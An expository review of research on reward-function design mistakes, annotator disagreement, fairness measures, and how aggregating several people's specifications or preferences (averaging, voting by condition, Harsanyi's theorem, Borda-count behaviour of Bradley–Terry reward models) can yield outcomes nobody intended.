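Researchers can test each reward function by training an agent on it and seeing what the agent does. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave the same goal to 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

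The agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to spend as many as possible of its 200 steps not hungry. It became hungry again whenever it stopped eating, it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the stated goal with two participants' functions:

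| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | Best strategy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alternate between water and food |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Stay hungry but not thirsty, if food and water are in opposite corners |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | Keep drinking and never eat |

Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This ranking may be sensible, but the agent maximises total reward. It could earn 0.3 points a step, or about 60 points over 200 steps, by standing at the water and drinking. If it went to eat, it risked losing a point for every step it spent hungry and thirsty on the way back.

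Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues found that 25 participants had ranked how good each situation was, as Participant 25 did, while only nine mentioned that rewards would add up over time. The participants could have just given a point for every step without hunger, which any of the available learning algorithms could have learned from, but all except one added other rewards or penalties.

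These differences were mistakes, because everyone was working towards the same stated goal and could earn a bonus for achieving it. Practitioners also find it hard to spot such mistakes in other people's functions. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, had 11 practitioners choose between pairs of reward functions for the same game. When shown only the functions, the practitioners chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and just over half of them did no better than chance.

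Two operators who write the same reward function can still get agents that behave differently if they train them differently. Booth and colleagues trained agents on one function with two learning algorithms, 30 times each. During training, the agents avoided hunger for an average of about 28 of the 200 steps with one algorithm and about 3 with the other.

### Eleven ways to land a spacecraft

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, a harder design task: setting eight weights in a reward function for a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft's main goal was to touch down on a landing pad. Everyone saw the same 15 pairs of video clips, with one expert's preferred landing marked in each pair, and tried to match the expert's preferences. Six of the practitioners also saw a score for how well their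 function reproduced the expert's choices, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

The researchers then trained agents on each person's final function and tested them in 125 landings. The table shows four of the eight weights. A negative distance weight rewards moving towards the pad, and a negative tilt weight rewards becoming more upright.

| Practitioner | Distance | Tilt | Crash | Safe landing | Landings on the pad |
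|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no score) | −1 | −1 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
| B (no score) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −2 | 100 | 0% |
| C (no score) | −55.5 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0% |
| D (no score) | 1 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
| E (no score) | −2,000 | −10 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| F (score) | −2 | −0.1 | −5 | 1,000 | 60% |
| G (score) | −1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 100% |
| H (score) | 3 | −2 | −5 | 5 | 0% |
| I (score) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 17% |
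| J (score) | −10 | −1.5 | −25 | 78 | 100% |
| K (score) | −100 | −100 | −50 | 10,000 | 99% |

Some of these weights are plainly mistakes. C rewarded crashing, and D and H rewarded moving away from the pad. The expert wanted neither, and none of the three functions produced a landing on the pad.

Other differences hardly affected the results. E's and K's agents both landed on the pad 99% of the time, although E's weight for distance, relative to the reward for a safe landing, was 200 times K's. But A's agents never landed on the pad and G's always did, even though A and G chose the same weights for distance, crashing and safe landing and differed only on tilt, speed and engine use.

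Checking a function against the expert's choices was not enough either. When there were no ties, A's function matched about 84% of those choices and G's about 81%. The score did seem to help. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time on average for the practitioners who received it and 20% for those who didn't. But with only 11 people, a few could account for much of the gap.

### Telling a different aim from a mistake

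Both experiments fixed the goal in advance, so the researchers could recognise mistakes. Real operators may also choose different weights because they want different things. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, for instance, Muslimani and colleagues trained some agents to drive aggressively and others timidly, using different learned rewards for overtaking and penalties for collisions. An observer who didn't know which style someone wanted could easily mistake weights meant for timid driving for a failed attempt at aggressive ones.

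Showing people the behaviour that their own function produces could reveal whether they made a mistake or wrote what they wanted. Participant 25 would presumably have rejected an agent that drank forever, which would reveal a mistake. If someone watched a cautious driver lose the race and was happy with it, the weights would reflect what they wanted.

People may still disagree about what they see, particularly about how an agent should do its task. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated clips of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task and at 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. The two were colleagues, and people with less in common might agree less.

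A reward function can also leave out something that almost everyone would want. In the same study, an agent trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two operators could both use this reward function even though neither wants such an agent.

Outside experiments, researchers often can't compare objectives because developers don't publish them in full. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on training self-driving cars and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function and related settings. For eight of the papers, the researchers explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

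### Choosing what counts as fair

Fairness measures give clearer evidence of different aims. Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant with a steady job and nobody else, and 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have steady jobs. The approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the model fails demographic parity, which requires equal rates. It passes conditional statistical parity, which compares only people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having a steady job. It also passes counterfactual fairness, because changing only an applicant's gender would not change the decision.

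In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people with no background in AI to choose among eight such measures for a credit-rating model. Each person explored the measures with an interactive tool, ranked their top three and decided how much unfairness to tolerate. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, six put counterfactual fairness first, and five put consistency first, which requires similar applicants to get similar results. Two people are counted twice in these totals because they each ranked two measures joint first. The remaining two people each chose a different measure. Nobody put demographic parity first, although researchers use it more than any other measure.

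Two people picked at random would share a first choice only about 29% of the time, and participants' reasons suggest they often wanted different things. Supporters of conditional statistical parity considered jobs and savings legitimate grounds for a decision. One person objected that age affects employment and credit history, so comparing people within those categories could be unfair. Supporters of counterfactual fairness wanted age, gender and foreign worker status to have no influence on the result. Some choices may also have reflected confusion, since eight people found the tool mentally demanding.

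The largest difference between groups that people would accept also varied widely, from 0 to 30 percentage points. If a model produced a gap of 7 points, ten of the 18 people would call it fair and the other eight would call it unfair.

Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of people with different preferences and asked each team to agree unanimously on how to measure fairness. Seventeen of the 18 took part. One team mostly used majority votes to narrow the options. In another, members took turns explaining their choices, but nobody changed their mind, so they looked for a compromise. The third held a debate in which two people did most of the arguing.

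All three teams combined conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, and one added consistency. Of the 17 people, 13 had a first choice included in these combinations. Two teams applied conditional statistical parity first and kept individual measures as a backup, and one of these two would use the backup only if an applicant complained. The third put counterfactual fairness first.

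The teams therefore reached agreement largely by including more measures, rather than by persuading everyone to prefer the same one. They also didn't have to agree on how much unfairness to allow, so teammates could apply the same measure to the same model and still disagree about whether it was fair.

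## Why do people disagree, and how much would clearer instructions remove?

Detailed instructions can remove most of the disagreement from a set of ratings. In one experiment, described below, they cut it by about three-quarters. Instructions can do this by supplying information that people lacked, or by requiring people to apply someone else's view instead of their own. Only the first brings people's views together, so whether instructions can do that depends on why people disagreed.

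### What divides people who compare answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of paired AI answers, mostly to real users' requests. One was MultiPref, the comparisons by experts and crowdworkers discussed earlier. The other was HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 across about 12,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 originally left out pairs with high disagreement, but its creators helped the researchers release the missing judgements.

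A pair counted as divided if people disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. The researchers read a random sample from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair could have several causes:

| Cause | What people disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
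|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing was better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model said it could not do the task | 4% | 4% |
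| Answer or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some people missed or took less seriously | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Unclear tasks caused the disagreement in about a fifth of the divided pairs. For example, when told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Safety caused disagreement only in MultiPref, which includes requests from a dataset about harmful behaviour, so how much each cause matters depends heavily on what users ask.

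Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements came from individual preferences rather than mistakes. However, the researchers assigned the categories by reading each pair themselves, and when three of them labelled the same examples, their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.58–0.59). Almost any two answers also differ in length, so someone looking for a cause could attribute a disagreement to length even if one annotator had chosen carelessly.

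Later work provides better, though mixed, evidence that length is a matter of taste. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length influenced people's ratings more than any other feature. Longer answers got a smaller ratings boost from people who had asked for shorter ones in their other conversations, which would be unlikely if their preferences about length were just noise. But requests about length within the same conversation had no detectable link to the ratings.

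### How reward models score divided answers

A reward model should ideally give two answers similar scores when people are split between them. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the two datasets, using either the majority's verdict on each pair or every individual judgement. The table shows how likely the models thought it was that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, on pairs they had not seen in training:

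| What people thought of the pair | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every judgement | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Were divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Had strong preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority verdicts was as confident about pairs that divided people as about pairs on which they agreed. Training on every judgement made the model less confident about both, but no better at distinguishing them. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair chosen at random, these models' score gaps would identify the divided one 44–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

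The researchers then trained a model to predict an average score for each answer and how widely people's scores would vary. It identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and was as good as the standard models at predicting which answer people preferred. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many people would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 65%. Both models are improvements, but they would still miss many disputes.

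AI judges were similarly decisive. One picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether a model should answer or refuse, the judge favoured the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Judges may also discourage models from asking users to clarify. Models did this for six unclear requests among the 50 most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real conversations, and the benchmark's judge marked down the model that asked in five of the six. This is a very small sample, but a developer who relied on such a judge could train a model not to check first, even though many operators want it to.

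### Lasting and random differences

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which follows a pattern that a model could learn. It also groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the material, the task or the annotator.

The same cause can produce random or systematic variation. If people guess what an ambiguous post means, their answers will vary at random. But their experience can also lead them to read it differently. For example, the survey cites a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Averaging the two groups' labels would hide that one group may have understood the posts better.

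Errors can follow a pattern too. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. One annotator was inconsistent, particularly towards the end of each set of texts, which suggested tiredness or overload rather than a different view of the arguments. The researchers left this person out of the final round.

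### The text, the annotator and the combination

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, compared how texts and annotators influenced ratings in four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive comments, using more than 300 text features and up to 19 annotator characteristics. In the two datasets they analysed in full, 16 of the 22 clear effects on ratings came from features of the text alone, such as the number of hateful words. No annotator characteristic, such as age or gender, had a clear effect by itself.

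Disagreement can't be attributed mostly to the text, because a feature of the text causes disagreement only if it affects people differently. If a slur raises everyone's rating by one point, people disagree as much as before. In one dataset, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In another, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Analyzing age alone could miss this because the two effects would partly cancel out.

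These patterns may not hold for new annotators. When Maurer and colleagues divided the annotators of a third dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. One moral value, how important people thought it was to protect the vulnerable from harm, had a clear effect in both halves. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator wanted the comment removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Those answers are so close to the rating that they do little to explain it.

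### Missing facts and expert judgement

Doctors' verdicts on AI answers provide an estimate of how much disagreement comes from missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two doctors had decided whether an answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of them. For part of the dataset, doctors had separately recorded whether each request left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, and whether the medical question itself was unsettled:

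| Uncertainty in the request | Cases on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only unsettled medicine | 13.4% |
| Missing facts or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Unsettled medicine made no difference to how much doctors disagreed, perhaps because they can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty. If filling in the missing facts reduced disagreement in the last group to about 13%, total disagreement in this part of the dataset would fall by about 31%. The real drop would probably be smaller, since unclear requests may also be harder to judge in other ways.

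Few disagreements seem to have come from some doctors being stricter than others, as differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. No medical specialty was notably more contentious than another. No doctor judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining disagreement could come from individual doctors judging inconsistently.

In one experiment, adding the missing information also had a modest effect. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) supplemented vague requests with details about the user, such as whether someone asking "Is coffee good for you?" had high blood pressure. Three people then judged each pair of answers. The share who gave the most common verdict was 66–71% without the details and 74–76% when both the judges and the models had them. Three people choosing at random between the first answer, the second and a tie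 would average 63%, so agreement was low without the details and still fairly low with them. The increase was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of models tested.

Experts can also disagree about what matters even when they have the same facts and criteria. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to judge AI responses about mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their disagreements were systematic. The paper attributes these disagreements to principled differences rooted in professional experience, but a sample of three is too small to show how common such differences are.

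### Asking for a view or imposing a standard

The largest reduction in disagreement came from instructions that told people which standard to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask for annotators' own views, from prescriptive ones, which ask them to apply a single standard. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and everyone in a group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

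| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help, apparently because people filled its gaps with their own views. The detailed guidelines helped, but nobody had to change their mind about what was hateful. Suppose half the annotators find a joke about an accent hateful and half do not. If the guidelines classify mocking an accent as not hateful, all of them can label the joke that way. The guideline writers have already decided how to label it, so the labels no longer show the annotators' disagreement.

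A company that enforces one content policy wants its annotators to apply that policy, whatever they think of it. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and challenge it. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, which ask annotators for their own views. Röttger and colleagues warn that a dataset whose creators never chose between the two approaches is of little use for either purpose, because it neither captures people's views clearly nor applies one standard consistently.

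Clearer instructions also help on less personal questions. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 political texts by whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. The three researchers labelled the same texts both times, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In the study of unstated arguments, alpha rose from 0.02 to 0.45 over three rounds of revised guidelines, most sharply after the researchers restricted the task to controversial content.

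Some disagreement remains even after careful revision of the guidelines. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) tested its guidelines on about 50 examples and fixed the problems before five people labelled each item. The five people gave five different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper treats as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. This is weak evidence, because the 1% figure leaves out cases where an ambiguous rule split the five people three to two.

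Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule putting every unclear text in the same category may raise agreement but make the labels less valid. For example, if a firm told its staff to label any doubtful message "not a contract", they would agree on nearly every message, but an assistant trained on their labels might delete real contracts.

### Judging the facts and judging the rule

Even when the rule is fixed, people's answers depend on whether they are asked to decide if it was broken. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group only said which features were present, and the researchers counted any of the three as a violation. The other group saw the rule and said whether the item broke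 it. Each group gave 20 judgements on each of 2,000 items per rule.

The two methods should logically give the same result, but people who judged only the facts produced more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15–20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 63% of the meals whose features were most disputed. Telling the people who judged only the facts what the judgements were about, such as whether a meal was healthy, did not remove the difference.

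Combining three answers could explain part of the difference. Someone who wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time would produce a false violation for 14% of acceptable items. But people who judged whether items broke the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that these people gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing someone does more harm than misdescribing a picture.

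Models trained on the factual answers learned this strictness and reported too many violations. This reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50–95% of the training data would. A developer who asks annotators "does this email contain personal information?" could therefore end up with a stricter assistant than one who asks "would sending this email break the privacy rule?". Detailed guidelines might not prevent this, because annotators can agree closely on whether a post meets a definition and still be stricter than they would be when enforcing the rule.

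### What clearer wording can remove

Clearer wording can remove disagreement that comes from missing facts, vague terms or uncertainty about what the task covers. The doctors' verdicts suggest that these causes could account for a substantial minority of all disagreement. Clearer wording does much less to reduce disagreement from carelessness and fatigue, for which the remedies are repeated questions, shorter sessions or more annotators.

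When people disagree because their tastes or values differ, clearer wording mostly hides the disagreement. If a rubric says that answers must be under 100 words, annotators will agree on which ones comply, but people who want more detail will still be dissatisfied. Similarly, psychiatrists could all learn to apply a rule about when to refuse a request, but some might still think the rule was dangerous.

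An operator could check for concealed disagreement by asking the same people what the rule requires in each case and what they would want the system to do. If they agreed on what the rule requires but not on what they wanted, the rule would be clear but the dispute would remain. Röttger and colleagues used separate groups to give their own views and to apply the guidelines, so their experiment can't show how many people applied a standard they disagreed with.

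## Can combining specifications produce behaviour that nobody intended?

When operators who share a system want different things, someone has to decide how to combine their specifications into one. In theory, the combined specification can produce behaviour that every operator would have forbidden, even if each original specification is sensible and the system follows the combined one perfectly.

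A result that everybody objects to is much worse than one that is nobody's first choice, as many good compromises are. Everybody objects to a result only if they had all ruled it out or would all have preferred the same alternative. Whether this can happen depends largely on how the specifications are combined.

### Averaging settings

Suppose two operators program a delivery robot to pass a post. One sets a path a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. Averaging the two paths makes the robot hit the post, although each operator would have preferred the other's path to a collision.

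Averaging over more operators doesn't necessarily help. If 60 steer one metre to the left of the post and 40 steer one metre to the right, the average path is 20 centimetres left of the post, so a robot half a metre wide still hits it.

Averaging people's settings is safe when every setting between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. Colleagues who want the office at 19°C and 21°C can probably both work at 20°C. But if one person tells an assistant to book the nine o'clock train and another asks for the eleven o'clock, there may be no train at ten. Similarly, if some people steer left around a post and others steer right, a system that learns the mean of their demonstrations could steer into the post. Choosing the most popular setting avoids this problem, but ignores everyone who wanted something else.

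### Averaging values

Instead of averaging settings, a system can average how much people value each outcome. Suppose two operators score what an assistant could do with old mail:

| | Delete | Archive | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second operator | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Archiving wins, though neither operator would have chosen it. Both prefer it to tossing a coin between deleting and keeping, which would be worth 0.5 to each on average. If they had each given archiving only 0.4, it would have come last, and the system would have had to give one of them their worst outcome.

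Averaging values would also have saved the robot. If every operator scores one outcome above another, the first also has the higher average, so an outcome can't win when everyone prefers the same alternative.

However, the method is vulnerable to differences in scale. If the first operator multiplied every score by 10, their ranking would stay the same, but the totals would become 10 for deleting, 6.6 for archiving and 1 for keeping. Operators therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Making everyone use a scale from 0 to 1 limits this, but it gives someone who hardly cares about old mail as much influence as someone who could lose a court case over it.

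### Voting on one condition at a time

Suppose a firm lets its agent pay an invoice only if the supplier is genuine, the goods have arrived and the price is right. Three managers check an invoice, and each thinks that a different condition has not been met:

| | Supplier genuine | Goods arrived | Price right | Would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
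| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agent takes a majority vote on each condition, all three pass and the agent pays an invoice that every manager would have refused. A panel of AI judges that voted separately on each line of a rubric could make the same mistake.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same pattern in a company owned by its employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they could bear the loss of pay, but every employee rejects the plan because each disputes one of these points. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The idea grew out of work by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager on courts, where a majority of judges can accept each element of a claim while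 only a minority accepts the whole claim.

Changing the size of the majority doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure that meets three conditions can always give the group a complete and consistent set of views that includes everything those views imply. The conditions are that the procedure works for any combination of rational individual views, treats all members equally, and decides every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. According to Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, this was the first of many such impossibility theorems.

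In practice, groups give something up. They can let one person decide, vote only on the conditions and accept whatever decision follows, or leave some questions undecided. If there are k propositions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees that the accepted ones are consistent. With three conditions and a decision, that means more than three-quarters, so all three managers would have to agree, and they agree only on not paying.

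The problem can be common. If each manager independently accepts each condition 80% of the time, then about 20% of the time voting by condition approves a payment that most of the managers would refuse. About 1% of the time, it approves a payment that all three would refuse.

Voting by condition can still be the better method if the conditions are matters of fact. Suppose each manager judges each condition correctly 80% of the time. When all three conditions are met, voting by condition approves the payment 72% of the time, while voting directly on the payment approves it only 52% of the time. When one condition is not met, voting by condition wrongly approves the payment 8% of the time, while voting directly does so 4% of the time. Voting directly is therefore better for a firm where wrong payments are a bigger problem than late ones.

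### Enforcing everyone's limits

If the system obeys every prohibition from every operator, the others cannot outvote any one operator's prohibition. But the combined prohibitions may leave nothing that the system is allowed to do.

Suppose a message in a shared inbox is more than a year old and contains a customer's bank details. The firm's solicitor forbids the assistant to delete or alter any message. Its privacy officer forbids it to keep bank details for more than a year. The assistant breaks one rule if it deletes the message and the other if it leaves the message alone. It could ask for help, but someone would still have to break or change one of the rules.

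Even when some actions remain permitted, the chance of a veto rises quickly with group size. In Yan's experiment, 10 of the 35 people who wrote standing rules chose "never" for private information. A random group of three of them would include at least one such person 65% of the time, and a group of ten 98% of the time. List and Pettit warn that a group which acts only when its members largely agree would usually be "in a state of suspended animation".

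Ranking operators by authority, as OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions, resolves these conflicts but breaks someone's limit. At least one operator then objects to the result, though the others may be satisfied.

### The argument for adding up values

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known justification for combining people's values in a weighted sum. His theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It also assumes that the group ranks gambles this way and prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. Under these assumptions, the group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values.

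The old mail example shows why, if we also assume that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Suppose both operators and the group value one outcome at 1 and another at 0. A gamble with a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second is then worth 0.6 to all of them. Both operators also value archiving at 0.6, so they are indifferent between archiving and the gamble. The group must be indifferent too, which means it also values archiving at 0.6.

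A coin toss between deleting and keeping the mail is worth 0.5 to both operators, so the group must value it at 0.5. The group's values for deleting and keeping must therefore average 0.5, but they could be 0.5 each, or 0.9 for deleting and 0.1 for keeping. In the latter case, the first operator would have nine times the second's weight, and the group would delete the mail.

*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the original theorem allows such unequal weights. Giving everyone equal weight requires a further assumption and a way to put different people's values on a common scale.

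Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount the economist Amartya Sen's argument that the theorem has little relevance to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The numbers in the theorem represent how people choose between gambles, and may not measure how much good each outcome does them. For example, the second operator may score archiving at 0.6 because they dislike risk, even if archived mail is of little use to them.

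Others object that a sum ignores equality. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but many people would consider the first answer fairer. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about which goals to give a powerful AI, replies that our intuitions about distributing goods may not apply to utility. For instance, extra money usually matters less to a rich person, and utility already accounts for this.

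That reply doesn't address fairness in how a decision is made. If a group values deleting and keeping equally, it might still prefer a coin toss to always deleting, because the toss gives both operators a chance. A group that ranks gambles by expected utility has to be indifferent between the coin toss and always deleting.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. The three managers all refuse to pay the invoice, but each for a reason the other two reject. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that paying would be a mistake than if they shared a reason.

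The theorem also doesn't cover an operator who says "never delete a contract" and means it however small the risk, because expected utility implies that a small enough risk of any bad outcome is worth taking for some benefit.

### What pooled preference training computes

Developers who train models on human preferences usually pool many people's comparisons and fit a single set of scores with the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, rather than asking people for their values. If everyone had the same values and chose as Bradley–Terry assumes, the scores would recover those values. When people's values differ, a single set of scores may not fit all the comparisons.

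Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it would win against alternatives chosen at random.

Training raises an answer's score to improve the fit if the answer wins more often than its score predicts, and lowers the score if it wins less often. Training stops when each answer's average predicted win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers end up ranked by how often they win. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

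This ranking can differ from the ranking by average value. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equally large groups value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

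Suppose people always choose the summary they value more. The first and third groups choose medium over short, and the second and third choose medium over long. Medium therefore wins 67% of its comparisons, while short and long each win 42%. Medium gets the highest score even though its average value is the lowest. With the drift penalty of 0.1 from earlier examples, the trained model would write medium summaries 99.8% of the time. A model trained on the average values would write them about 2% of the time.

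The gap depends on how consistently people choose. In Shirali and colleagues' example, each group chooses with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Medium summaries then win only 50.3% of their comparisons, and the trained model would write them 36% of the time. That is still far more often than the average values justify, but mostly because the comparisons make people look almost indifferent.

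Medium is the third group's first choice and the other two groups' second choice, so not everybody objects to it. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers acceptable to many people over answers that divide them. Critics of the rule complain that it rewards blandness.

Annotators may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the first and second groups both pretended to like medium least, medium would fall from first place to last, and short and long would tie. Each group would then have an even chance of getting its favourite, and that chance would be worth 2 on average instead of 1. But if only the second group lied, long would win, which that group likes least.

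### Who wins depends on the competition

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much groups with different political leanings valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They then calculated how the options would rank if people compared them in pairs. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the winner for 136 (9%). These were simulated comparisons of survey options, so the rate for AI answers could be quite different.

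Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with near-copies. If a model produces ten versions of one answer and one version of another, the extra versions can change both answers' scores even though nobody's preferences have changed. Models tend to give similar answers to the same request, so the training data may contain many near-copies.

### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons also give little information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions. A minority come from low-income families and would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while most would rather read about something else. Suppose a fifth of the students are low-income and each gains 10 points of value from the information, while every other student loses 1 point. Including it would raise average value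 by 1.2 points, but 80% of students would vote to leave it out.

Comparisons between answers can hide large differences in value, even when people choose more consistently the stronger their preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct cases like the following. A fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. Suppose the chance of choosing one answer over another is 1/(1 + e^(−5d)), where d is the difference in value. The minority then choose the special answer 99% of the time and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. All the other comparisons are also even. The results are almost the same as if nobody cared which answer they got, although the special answer is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others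 only 0.08.

If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can reliably find the special answer. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. For choices as consistent as those above, the best possible method has a distortion of about 2.5, so it can guarantee only 39% of the achievable value. Pooled preference training has a higher distortion, but no more than about 6.4, which guarantees 16%.

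Those limits don't account for the drift penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting behaviour. With the penalty, the distortion of pooled training can grow exponentially as people choose more consistently. This can happen if most comparisons involve a popular answer that the model rarely gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well and the rest badly, but the penalty then forces the trained model to choose among the other answers, whose scores are unreliable.

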